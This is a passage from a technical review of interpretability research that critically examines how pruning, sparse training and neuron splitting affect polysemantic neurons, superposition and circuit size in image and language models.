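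Some of the circuits were tiny. One channel in AlexNet's third convolutional layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and 13 of them were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the originals. Other channels lost their response much earlier in pruning. When Hamblin and colleagues kept only 0.1 percent of the kernels in a version of AlexNet trained to be sparse, about 81 percent of the circuits no longer had any path from the image to the target.

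### Terriers and metal cylinders

Hamblin and colleagues looked for polysemantic neurons in the sparse AlexNet, which they had finetuned with a penalty that pushed whole kernels towards zero. This reduced its accuracy from 56.6 to 53.0 percent. For each channel, they took the 300 strongest activations, each from a different image, and recorded the activations of all the channels in the same layer at that position. They then clustered these lists of values. If a channel's top images form distinct clusters, the layer's other channels distinguish between things that the channel itself does not.

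One such channel, conv5:9, responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues used ActGrad to extract a circuit for each group of images, keeping between 50 and 0.5 percent of the relevant kernels. As they removed more kernels, each circuit's activations departed from their original values sooner for the other group's images than for its own. The two circuits used largely the same kernels in the first layer but diverged in later layers. A channel that responds to monkey faces and written text gave similar results.

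As a control, they divided the terrier and cylinder images at random into two mixed halves and extracted a circuit for each. The two circuits used largely the same kernels, and each preserved the response to the other half about as well as to its own. The separation between terriers and cylinders therefore doesn't come merely from testing a circuit on images that weren't used to extract it.

The error measure is the absolute difference from the original activation, so a large error could mean that the response to the other group rose instead of disappearing. However, images generated for the two circuits look clearly different, which supports the interpretation that the response disappeared. The sparse training may also have made the paths easier to separate than they would be in an ordinary AlexNet.

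### Learning which weights to keep

Anand and colleagues adapted the method in a course project at Brown University. They also used a sparse AlexNet, but trained a mask to choose individual weights. The network's own weights stay fixed, and each one gets a trainable number m that determines how much of it to keep:

mask = 1 / (1 + e^(−tm))

During training, t rises from 1 to 200, which makes the mask almost binary. The mask value rises from 0.51 to 0.99995 for m = 0.05 and falls from 0.49 to 0.00005 for m = −0.05. The loss is lower when the neuron is active on the chosen cluster and inactive on other images, and a penalty on the sum of the mask values removes weights that contribute too little.

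The masks consistently kept between 3 and 7 percent of the weights. Anand and colleagues report that the scoring methods stopped working well when they kept less than 10 percent. Their main example is unit 255 in layer 10, which responds to dogs and stripes. (Layer 10 is AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, because the software also numbers the operations between convolutions.) In the full network, the unit's activations for the two groups overlapped. The learned mask for dogs and the scoring methods all separated them, and the learned mask and FORCE did so most. Three other units in layers 8 and 10 showed the same trend.

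Four units is a small sample, and Anand and colleagues judged the separation by looking at plots of the activations. The generated images are less convincing than the plots. Those for the stripe circuit seem to alternate more, but many images have large white spots and don't clearly show dogs or stripes. Anand and colleagues suggest that the clusters may have been too small or the circuits too sparse. They also found that a mask sometimes substantially changed the unit's response to images outside the mask's training data, so the mask may not isolate the original computation.

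Another problem is that the mask's loss directly rewards losing the other response. Hamblin's scores reward a circuit only for preserving one response, so the loss of the other is a finding. More than a million weights lead to a unit in this layer, and a mask with that many adjustable entries might learn to separate almost any two sets of images, including two random halves of the dog images. Anand and colleagues don't mention a control for this.

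Anand and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that a neuron's meanings arise through statistically independent processes. Separate circuits don't establish this, because two paths with no weights in common can still be active together if dogs and stripes often appear in the same photographs. They didn't measure how often dogs and stripes appear together.

### Splitting units without deleting weights

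Other researchers use the same differences between upstream paths to split neurons, but leave the network's output unchanged. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, studied the penultimate layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. For each unit k, they took the 100 images that activated it most and calculated how much each channel i in the layer below contributed:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

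Here Aᵢ and Aₖ are the activations of the channel and the unit. Each image has a list of contributions, and the k-means algorithm sorts these lists into groups. Each group defines a "virtual" neuron. When a new image activates the unit, the active virtual neuron is the one whose group centre is closest to the image's list.

One unit that responded to shaggy dogs and mazes split into a dog neuron and a maze neuron. Another split into a neuron for printed letters and one for orcas. To score the splits, Dreyer and colleagues cropped the images to the relevant regions and measured distances between the crops' embeddings in CLIP, an image encoder. PURE's groups were tighter and further apart than groups based on activations in the unit's own layer, and nearly as well separated as groups made by comparing the crops directly with DINOv2, a vision model. This held for all three ResNets and for two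 to five groups per unit. They show the distances only in plots.

They estimate that a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 units show a larger improvement when split, which suggests that most units in the layer are fairly clean. However, they describe three of five randomly chosen units as polysemantic, so the share of clean units is uncertain. K-means always returns the number of groups requested, even for a unit with one meaning. CLIP can also make a false split look like an improvement. Unit 271 appears to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP puts the dogs and windmills in separate groups.

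In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) build the split between a channel's meanings into the network itself. They look in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 for channels that matter to at least two classes. A channel matters to a class if it supplies more than 3 percent of the layer's contribution to the class score in over 75 percent of that class's training images. Two dog breeds could share a channel because both have fur, so the researchers also compare the channel's average upstream contributions for the two classes. They count the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity is below 0.5. Channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, has a similarity of 0.47.

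They then replace the channel with three new ones. The first keeps the inputs for clocks and the shared inputs, the second keeps those for cauliflowers and the shared inputs, and the third keeps only the shared inputs. If these sets of inputs contribute D, C and S, the original value is

D + C + S = (D + S) + (C + S) − S

Subtracting the third channel corrects for counting the shared inputs twice, so the network's output doesn't change. Across all the split channels, the average activations on validation images were the following percentages of the original channel's activation.

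| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Shared channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First class | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| Second class | −21 | 125 | 0 |

(The text of Hesse and colleagues swaps the two negative figures. Their table is more plausible, because each row should add up to about 100.)

The separation is clean and holds on images that weren't used to make the split. But Hesse and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and selected channels whose upstream contributions already differed between classes. The results therefore show only that mixed channels of this kind can be separated.

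### Do separate paths show superposition?

Hamblin and colleagues reason that if a neuron responds to cats and cars because they share a hidden property, its response to one should be impossible to isolate from its response to the other. If the neuron instead combines two separate features, each response should have its own path through the network.

Another of their experiments weakens this argument. A channel in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, conv4:53, appears to detect concentric circles. They showed the channel quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and rotations, and extracted a circuit for one arc that activated it strongly. The circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes, but not to arcs at other rotations. A circuit for a second rotation behaved the same way, and the two circuits shared less than a tenth of their kernels.

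The circle detector thus splits into separate paths even though it seems to have one meaning. Its paths overlap even less than those for terriers and metal cylinders, which share most of their first layer. A network can build one concept from separate paths. The grocery-store neuron described earlier, for example, could have one path for rows of produce and another for storefronts. Separate paths are evidence against a neuron detecting a simple visual property, such as smooth surfaces, through one common set of filters, but they don't rule out a broader concept that the network recognises in several ways.

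Even when the two meanings are unrelated, the layer may have enough dimensions to represent all its features without superposition. For example, in the rotated pair described earlier, deleting one connection isolates a feature as cleanly as in any of these studies, yet the layer has no superposition. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that mixed channels can arise either from superposition or from features that don't line up with the channels.

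The kinds of meanings that share a neuron don't show whether crowding or chance is the cause either. Clocks and cauliflowers seldom appear in the same photograph, as we would expect if crowding were the cause. But the same is true of most pairs of ImageNet classes, so chance collisions would also tend to join things that seldom appear together.

Testing for superposition requires counting features across the whole layer, because a single neuron gives only one coordinate of each feature's direction. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to splitting every neuron, which might seem to provide this count. It applies a method similar to that of Hesse and colleagues to DINOv2, using ImageNet photographs without labels. The method clusters each neuron's upstream contributions and divides the neuron's weights among subunits that add up exactly to the original.

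In one setting, the method split 673 of a layer's 768 neurons, giving about four subunits per original neuron overall, or some 3,000 in total. The layer may have fewer features than subunits because, as Bağcı and colleagues point out, different neurons can have subunits for the same concept. For example, splitting both neurons of the rotated pair would give two subunits for A and two for B, although the pair represents only two features. Rotation is a realistic possibility here because these 768 values feed into the vector that a transformer passes between blocks, and that vector's axes have no special role.

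The subunits appear cleaner than the original neurons. In the main comparison, a score for similarity among the images that most activate a unit rose from 36 to 65 percent, and random splits of the weights did much worse. The correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of its best-matching concept rose from 0.10 to 0.34. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation, so even the subunits respond to much besides their main concept.

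A proper count would require merging subunits that carry the same feature and testing how many of the remaining features can be read separately, which none of these studies did.

### Why ordinary pruning can leave both meanings

These results may seem to conflict with Frankle and Bau's finding that the number of interpretable units in ResNet-50 held steady until pruning had removed about 83 percent of the weights. If a neuron's meanings have separate paths, one might expect heavy pruning to cut some of those paths and leave neurons with fewer meanings.

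But ordinary pruning doesn't favour one meaning over another. In the example of the dog and stripe neuron, both magnitude and the score on an equal mix of images rank the brightness connection lowest, and removing it leaves both meanings in place. The stripes connection is removed first only when the score leaves out the neuron's response to stripes.

A rare meaning could still disappear by accident. If striped images made up 1 percent of the sample and dog images the rest, the average score of the stripes connection would fall to 0.054, below the 0.08 for brightness. Magnitude pruning, which Frankle and Bau used, wouldn't make this cut because it doesn't use the images. It could remove a meaning that depends on many small weights, but it might just as easily remove parts of both paths.

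The small size of the isolated circuits doesn't make such a loss inevitable. Two circuits that each use 5 percent of the weights use at most 10 percent together, so a network that keeps 17 percent could contain both. Other neurons also need weights, but neurons can share much of the network below them, as the terrier and cylinder circuits share the first layer.

Retraining also works against separating a neuron's meanings. Hamblin and colleagues keep the remaining weights fixed, so a path they cut stays broken. After ordinary pruning, researchers usually retrain the network to classify every kind of image again. If later layers use both of a neuron's meanings, this retraining may strengthen whatever remains of both paths.

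## Pruning compared with training sparse or wider networks

Heavy pruning changed the units of ImageNet networks less than one might expect, possibly because it came after training. Training had already determined which features share a neuron, and deleting weights may leave that arrangement mostly in place. A network that has few weights during training might arrange its features differently.

The lottery ticket procedure already tests a version of this idea, because the network repeats most of its training with few connections. Frankle and Bau applied it to ResNet-50, and the number of interpretable units didn't rise. But the early weights and the choice of connections came from a dense network, and their networks kept a far larger fraction of their weights than the sparsest language models do.

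### Language models pruned without retraining

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, removed up to 60 percent of the weights from three small language models, by magnitude or with Wanda, without retraining. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer before and after pruning and compared the two sets of feature directions. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other set were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

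They then sorted the dense model's features into fifths by how often each was active. The table shows the share of each fifth that survived, along with the model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain its predictions of the next token are. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
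| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 64.2 → 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 30% | 64.2 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, so pruning damages them more easily. This would be surprising, because dropping rare features does the least harm in the toy models, and in ResNet-50, objects and scenes disappeared before simpler concepts.

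However, the matching has a serious weakness, because most of the matches probably come from SAEs sharing a random seed. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds matched on fewer than 4 percent of their features, while SAEs trained on the dense Gemma 3 and on a copy with 30 percent of its weights pruned by Wanda matched on 67 percent. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as proof that they are measuring real effects of pruning, but the SAEs for the dense and pruned models used the same seed, so they apparently started from the same directions. Without the shared seed, they should not match more often than two SAEs trained on the same dense model.

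The shared start could also explain why rare features seem to survive. An entry that is seldom active gets few updates, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs. Matching SAEs trained from different starts, or measuring how far each direction moved during training, would test this.

Another experiment avoids the problem by using a single SAE that other researchers trained on the dense Gemma 3. The SAE left 1.1 percent of the variation in the dense model's activations unexplained, and 2.4 percent after Wanda removed half the weights, so the activations stayed mostly within the old directions, as the timing explanation predicts. But the model had practically stopped working, with its perplexity rising from 64 to about 34,000. Finding the old directions in one layer is therefore poor evidence that a network still computes the same things.

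Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to the output. They deleted one feature at a time from the SAE's reconstruction, fed the result back into the model, and measured how much its predictions changed. The 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features had almost the same effect, differing by at most 1.2 percent. This test may not be very informative about the features, because the SAE's reconstruction errors also change the predictions. In the dense Gemma 3, the SAE left 37 percent of the variation unexplained, which could easily affect the predictions more than deleting a single feature.

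The study also cannot show whether superposition changed. In Gemma 3, all 9,216 entries of the SAE were in use at every level of pruning, so the number of active entries could not rise.

### Neurons that pruning damages most

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, studied why pruning harms some neurons in language models more than others. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution of a neuron's outputs is from a bell curve. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. In each layer, a few neurons had outputs far from a bell curve. These neurons gave very different outputs for similar inputs and mattered a great deal for accuracy. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that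 the two properties track each other closely in Llama 3.1 8B.

To see why such a neuron is fragile, suppose it has weights of 1 and 5, and its two inputs are (1, 0) on one text and (1, 0.2) on another. The inputs are nearly the same, but the neuron outputs 1 for the first text and 2 for the second. Across both texts, the first input has a size of 1.41 and the second a size of 0.2, so Wanda scores the weights 1.41 and 1.0 and deletes the weight of 5. The neuron now outputs 1 for both texts. Pruning would have done much less damage to a neuron that only had to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

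The neurons that Sawmya and colleagues call highly entangled aren't necessarily polysemantic in the usual sense. A neuron that detects one rare feature has only one meaning, but its outputs are far from a bell curve because they are near zero on most inputs and high on a few. If a neuron instead adds up many small, independent signals, its outputs will be close to a bell curve even though it is thoroughly mixed. The results are therefore good evidence that pruning damages neurons that make fine distinctions, but they don't establish that it damages neurons with many meanings.

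### Training with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a fully dense network and gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero.

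At this level of sparsity, each neuron has only a handful of inputs. One model in a replication by Jacob Drori had 4,096 channels available as inputs to each neuron and kept 1 weight in 500. That left about eight inputs per neuron, compared with about 230 for the AlexNet channel in the earlier example of 90 percent pruning. With so few inputs, a neuron has little room to combine parts of unrelated features.

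Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss, using the method that Zhang later adapted for image models, and counted the connections between its nodes. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well.

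One 12-node circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's nine connections are among the 41 that link its four main components to the rest of the model.

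Some of the nodes in this circuit had a single meaning across the training distribution, but others didn't. Gao and colleagues say that concepts in the more complex circuits are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the network, or that even wider models would remove it.

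For the same capability, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, sparser models are also worse at predicting code.

The 16-fold reduction does not isolate the effect of timing, because Gao and colleagues compared sparse models with dense ones, not with wide models pruned to the same sparsity after training. Their models also start dense and lose weights during training, so the method is a kind of early, gradual pruning. It differs from the pruning in the ImageNet studies in when it removes weights, how many it removes, and in letting deleted weights return.

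Edge counts can also fall just because connections are sparser everywhere, as in Zhang's pruned vision transformers. Drori's replication helps with this problem because it counts nodes.

### Drori's objection to the circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on short stories and largely reproduced the main result. On two tasks, the circuits in sparse models had fewer nodes than those in a dense model with the same loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest.

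But Drori argues that these circuits may not show what the model does. The search looks for any set of nodes that performs the task once everything else is switched off, and such a set might work in a way that the full model doesn't. Drori found four signs of this:

- The search found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to predict "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of predicting "she" or "he".
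- In one full model, an attention head focused on the person's name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word and relied on other nodes that were active only on names.
- Some nodes changed their meaning. One was active in the positive direction on men's names in the full model, and in the negative direction on women's names in the circuit.
- Circuits often failed on slightly different sentences. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that gave it almost none.

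LayerNorm may cause part of the problem, because switching off nodes makes it amplify those that remain, an effect Zhang's clamp prevents. When Drori held LayerNorm's scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so this correction isn't enough by itself.

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than the averages that Gao and colleagues used, but later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. In the comments on the post, one reader praised the evidence that nodes change their behaviour, but was surprised by the result with zeros, having generally found the opposite. Another had seen similar failures in related work, and explained that a search can choose which nodes to remove so that their effects cancel. This reader suggested letting an adversary choose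 which of the discarded nodes to switch off, since a faithful circuit should still work whatever the choice.

Gao and colleagues had already written that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. One of their results doesn't depend on the search being right. Their circuit for counting brackets takes an average over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The complete model made those errors, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the bracket circuit, but it doesn't test the other circuits.

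Drori's objection is to the search, not the sparse training, so it leaves open whether sparse training produces cleaner neurons. That should be tested on the intact model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in models from both Gao and Drori, and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. In earlier small simulations in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), however, sparse weights did not lead neurons to separate the underlying variables.

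### Small circuits from a finished network

If small circuits required sparse training, nobody should be able to find them in an ordinary trained network. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried to do so by rewriting the network's weights. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This places a new set of units between the layer's inputs and outputs. Unit i reads a few inputs through column i of A and writes to a few outputs through row i of B. The fitting procedure limits the total number of nonzero entries in A and B, and within that limit it minimises the average of

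‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the layer's inputs h. The errors therefore fall mostly on inputs that the network rarely receives.

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small, an older language model, and in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. They ranked the new units by estimated effect on a task, then tested whether the top units were enough to do the task and whether removing them impaired it. On all four tasks in GPT-2, their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits from two methods that train replacement parts. Fitting the matrices took less than 1 percent of the data those methods used.

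They also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, and compared the result with a model trained under a limit on nonzero weights, as in Gao and colleagues' work. Both had 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 68 percent fewer than the dense matrices. After they retrained the nonzero entries of A and B, the rewritten model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for the sparse-trained one. On two tasks, the two models' circuits were broadly similar in size. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly affected its performance, or even improved it, so the model didn't depend on them. The rewritten model's circuits passed this removal test on all four tasks.

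This is decent evidence that small circuits don't require a limit during training, at least at moderate sparsity. It doesn't rule out an advantage for such a limit at 1 weight in 1,000, where Gao and colleagues trained their sparsest models. The method's low data requirement also excludes the data used to train GPT-2, its starting point.

The circuits consist of new units, though, and GPT-2's own neurons may be as polysemantic as before. Yan and colleagues don't assume that each unit has only one meaning, and they warn that a different sample or starting point could produce different units. The comparison with sparse training is therefore about circuit size, not polysemanticity or superposition.

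Ordinary neurons may also be a better starting point for finding circuits than was assumed in these studies. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely with its feed-forward neurons as with SAE features. A circuit found in a dense model could therefore be large partly because of the method used to find it.

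### More neurons with the same number of weights

Gao and colleagues also found that making a model wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, improved both its predictions and the size of its circuits. This suggests that a shortage of neurons may be part of the problem. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested the idea directly by splitting the neurons of small classifiers:

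1. Train a dense network for 25 passes through the data, until it has nearly stopped improving.
2. Replace each neuron with α copies, where α is usually 2 or 4.
3. Divide the original neuron's inputs among the copies, so that each input weight survives in exactly one of them.
4. Copy the output weights to every new neuron, then delete the smallest weights until the total number of nonzero weights is the same as before.
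5. Train the wider network for another 25 passes, and give the original network the same extra training as a control.

If a neuron responds to cats through whiskers and fur, and to cars through wheels and windscreens, a good split gives the whisker and fur inputs to one copy and the wheel and windscreen inputs to the other. A random split might give the whisker and wheel inputs to the same copy.

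The first experiments used logical formulas, so the features were known. Each formula had several clauses of four inputs and was true if all four inputs of at least one clause were on. With eight clauses and eight neurons, the dense network reached 78.7 percent accuracy. Splitting every neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4 percent when the split kept each clause's inputs together, and to 88.7 percent when the split was random.

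Even random splits can help because they reduce the expected number of collisions between clauses. Two clauses collide in a new neuron only if all eight of their inputs go to it. When each neuron is split into α copies, an input goes to a particular copy with probability 1/α, so all eight go there with probability 1/α⁸. There are α times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to 1/α⁷ of its former value, or 1/128 when α = 2.

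However, random splits also break up clauses. If a neuron's 32 inputs are split evenly and at random between two new neurons, a given clause's four inputs have about a 10 percent chance of staying together. With eight original neurons, roughly 43 percent of clauses would have no new neuron that receives all four of their inputs. That may be why random splits did worse than splits by clause, although further training can partly make up for it.

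Kong and colleagues measured interference using Scherlis and colleagues' feature capacity, summed over all features, and the average cosine similarity between the weights of different neurons. After splitting, capacity generally rose and similarity fell, and both changes accompanied gains in accuracy.

Splitting neurons moves both measures in this direction even without further training. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons doubles the limit. Two copies of the same neuron share no inputs, so their similarity is zero. Splitting each neuron's inputs in two at random leaves copies of different neurons sharing about a quarter of the inputs and shortens each weight vector by a factor of about √2, so their similarity should fall by half on average before any further training. The accuracy results are therefore better evidence that splitting helps than the measures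 of interference are.

Kong and colleagues then tested splitting on image datasets, including ImageNet. The network's input was CLIP's representation of each image, and CLIP's weights stayed fixed. Splitting doubled accuracy in some of the narrowest networks and helped less as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a 32-neuron network split in four was as accurate as a dense network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. The gains shrank less with width when the number of classes also increased. Splitting also improved the accuracy of a small convolutional network trained on raw CIFAR-100 images.

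These results suggest that the narrow networks had enough weights but too few neurons. This is consistent with the theoretical result that the number of weights sets the basic limit on computation, because a network can run out of neurons long before it reaches that limit. Separating the inputs also matters, because a control with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights, in which copies could share inputs, generally did worse.

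On the image tasks, grouping inputs that seemed to belong together worked no better than splitting them at random. Nobody knows the true features in these tasks, so the gains are consistent with reduced crowding but don't demonstrate it.

Ordinary weight pruning does not add these extra neurons. Removing three quarters of a layer's weights and splitting with α = 4 both leave each neuron with about a quarter of its inputs, but splitting also produces four times as many neurons. If the ImageNet networks had too few neurons, pruning would not have fixed that.

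### Is timing the explanation?

Late pruning can reorganise a network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained tiny networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Over several rounds, they removed one neuron from each pair with similar activity and retrained the network. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetrical patterns.

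Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. A network's score is the share of weights that passed this test. Their method scored between 0.05 and 0.86, depending on the picture and the training algorithm. The lottery ticket procedure, Wanda and a third pruning method all scored zero with the same number of weights. The score measures how robust a picture is, not how many meanings a neuron has, and the networks differ greatly from image classifiers. But the results show that pruning methods with the same timing and sparsity can produce very different networks.

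Timing is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the ImageNet results. The networks of Gao and colleagues, which provide the strongest case for early sparsity, were also sparser and wider. A fair test would give several wide ImageNet networks the same total amount of training and reduce them to the same number of weights, removing the weights early in some and late in others. Researchers would then need to count both the features in each network and the meanings of each neuron.
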